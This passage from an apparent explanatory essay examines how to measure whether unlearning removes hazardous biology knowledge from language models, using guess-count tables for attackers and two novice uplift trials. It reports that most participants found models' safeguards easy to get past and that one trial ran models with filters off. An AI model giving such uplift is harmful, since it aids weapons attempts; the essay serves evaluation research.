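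| Attacker's source | Right option ranked first at each step | Average trials if only the whole can be tested | Average trials if each step can be tested alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 73 | 8 |
| Unlearned model | 40% | 319 | 11 |
| Blind guessing | 25% | 513 | 12.5 |

Unlearning raises the average guess number for a single step from 1.6 to 2.2. If a trial takes two weeks and tests only the whole procedure, this small increase adds more than nine years to the search. If the attacker can test each step alone, it adds six weeks. The guess number for a single fact is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it which case applies. Whether the attacker gets feedback along the way matters more than that number.

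The stopping rule also depends on time, because checking a candidate now takes weeks of work and risks exposing the attacker. Few attackers would carry on for 73 such trials, let alone 319.

The example still overstates how useful guess counts are, because it assumes that a failed trial rules out a combination. Unlike a rejected password, a procedure that fails may still be correct, because the person may have carried it out badly. If a beginner succeeds with the right procedure only one time in five, they need 14 failures in a row before they can be 95 percent confident that the instructions are wrong.

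Guess counts probably fit cybersecurity better than biology. An attacker can often see within seconds whether a step in software has worked, and a program can repeat the attempt thousands of times without slowing down or making more mistakes.

### What novices achieve with a model's help

Researchers can also give people a task and measure how much a model helps them, instead of counting guesses. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Participants answered difficult questions and solved computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for some of them. Those with access to language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. Nearly 90 percent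 of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

Several of these tests are much harder to pass by guessing than WMDP. On those, the test-taker must pick every correct statement from a list of 4 to 10, and a list of ten has 1,024 possible answers.

The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. A guess count for a model would not measure this gap, because it is based on an attacker who makes the best use of every candidate.

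Success on paper translated only weakly into success in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices over eight weeks in summer 2025. All had internet access, and 77 also had the leading models of the time, with safety filters switched off. They worked without instruction on five tasks that together resembled a procedure for making a virus, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The virus used in the tasks does not cause disease.

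Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled the results of all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

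The results were clearer for partial progress. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with models had got that far. In the cell-growing task, that group also succeeded about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. Attempts are the closest laboratory equivalent to guesses, and the researchers counted them for people doing the work.

In one of the trial's tasks, the models often suggested the wrong materials. Participants with models sent their first requests sooner than those without, but did not ask for the right materials any more often. They had plenty of candidates but seemingly no good way to tell which were right. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because a video shows what a healthy cell culture looks like and how to handle it.

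The two studies used models of the same generation, so the difference in results probably comes mostly from the tasks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, and people have had more practice using them. Earlier tests by Anthropic had already given more cause for concern. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic found in trials with novices that its models gave notable help with acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to its decision to place Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety level. They add that earlier trials of this kind had very few participants, some only eight to ten.

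Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Hong and colleagues tested an unlearned model. To measure in this way whether know-how was deleted, researchers could give one group the original model, a second the unlearned model and a third only the internet. If the deletion worked, the second group would do no better than the third at the dangerous task but as well as the first at harmless ones. At the completion rates in Hong and colleagues' trial, 77 people per group would be far too few to show this by counting finished procedures alone, so researchers would also have to compare how far people got and how many attempts each step took.
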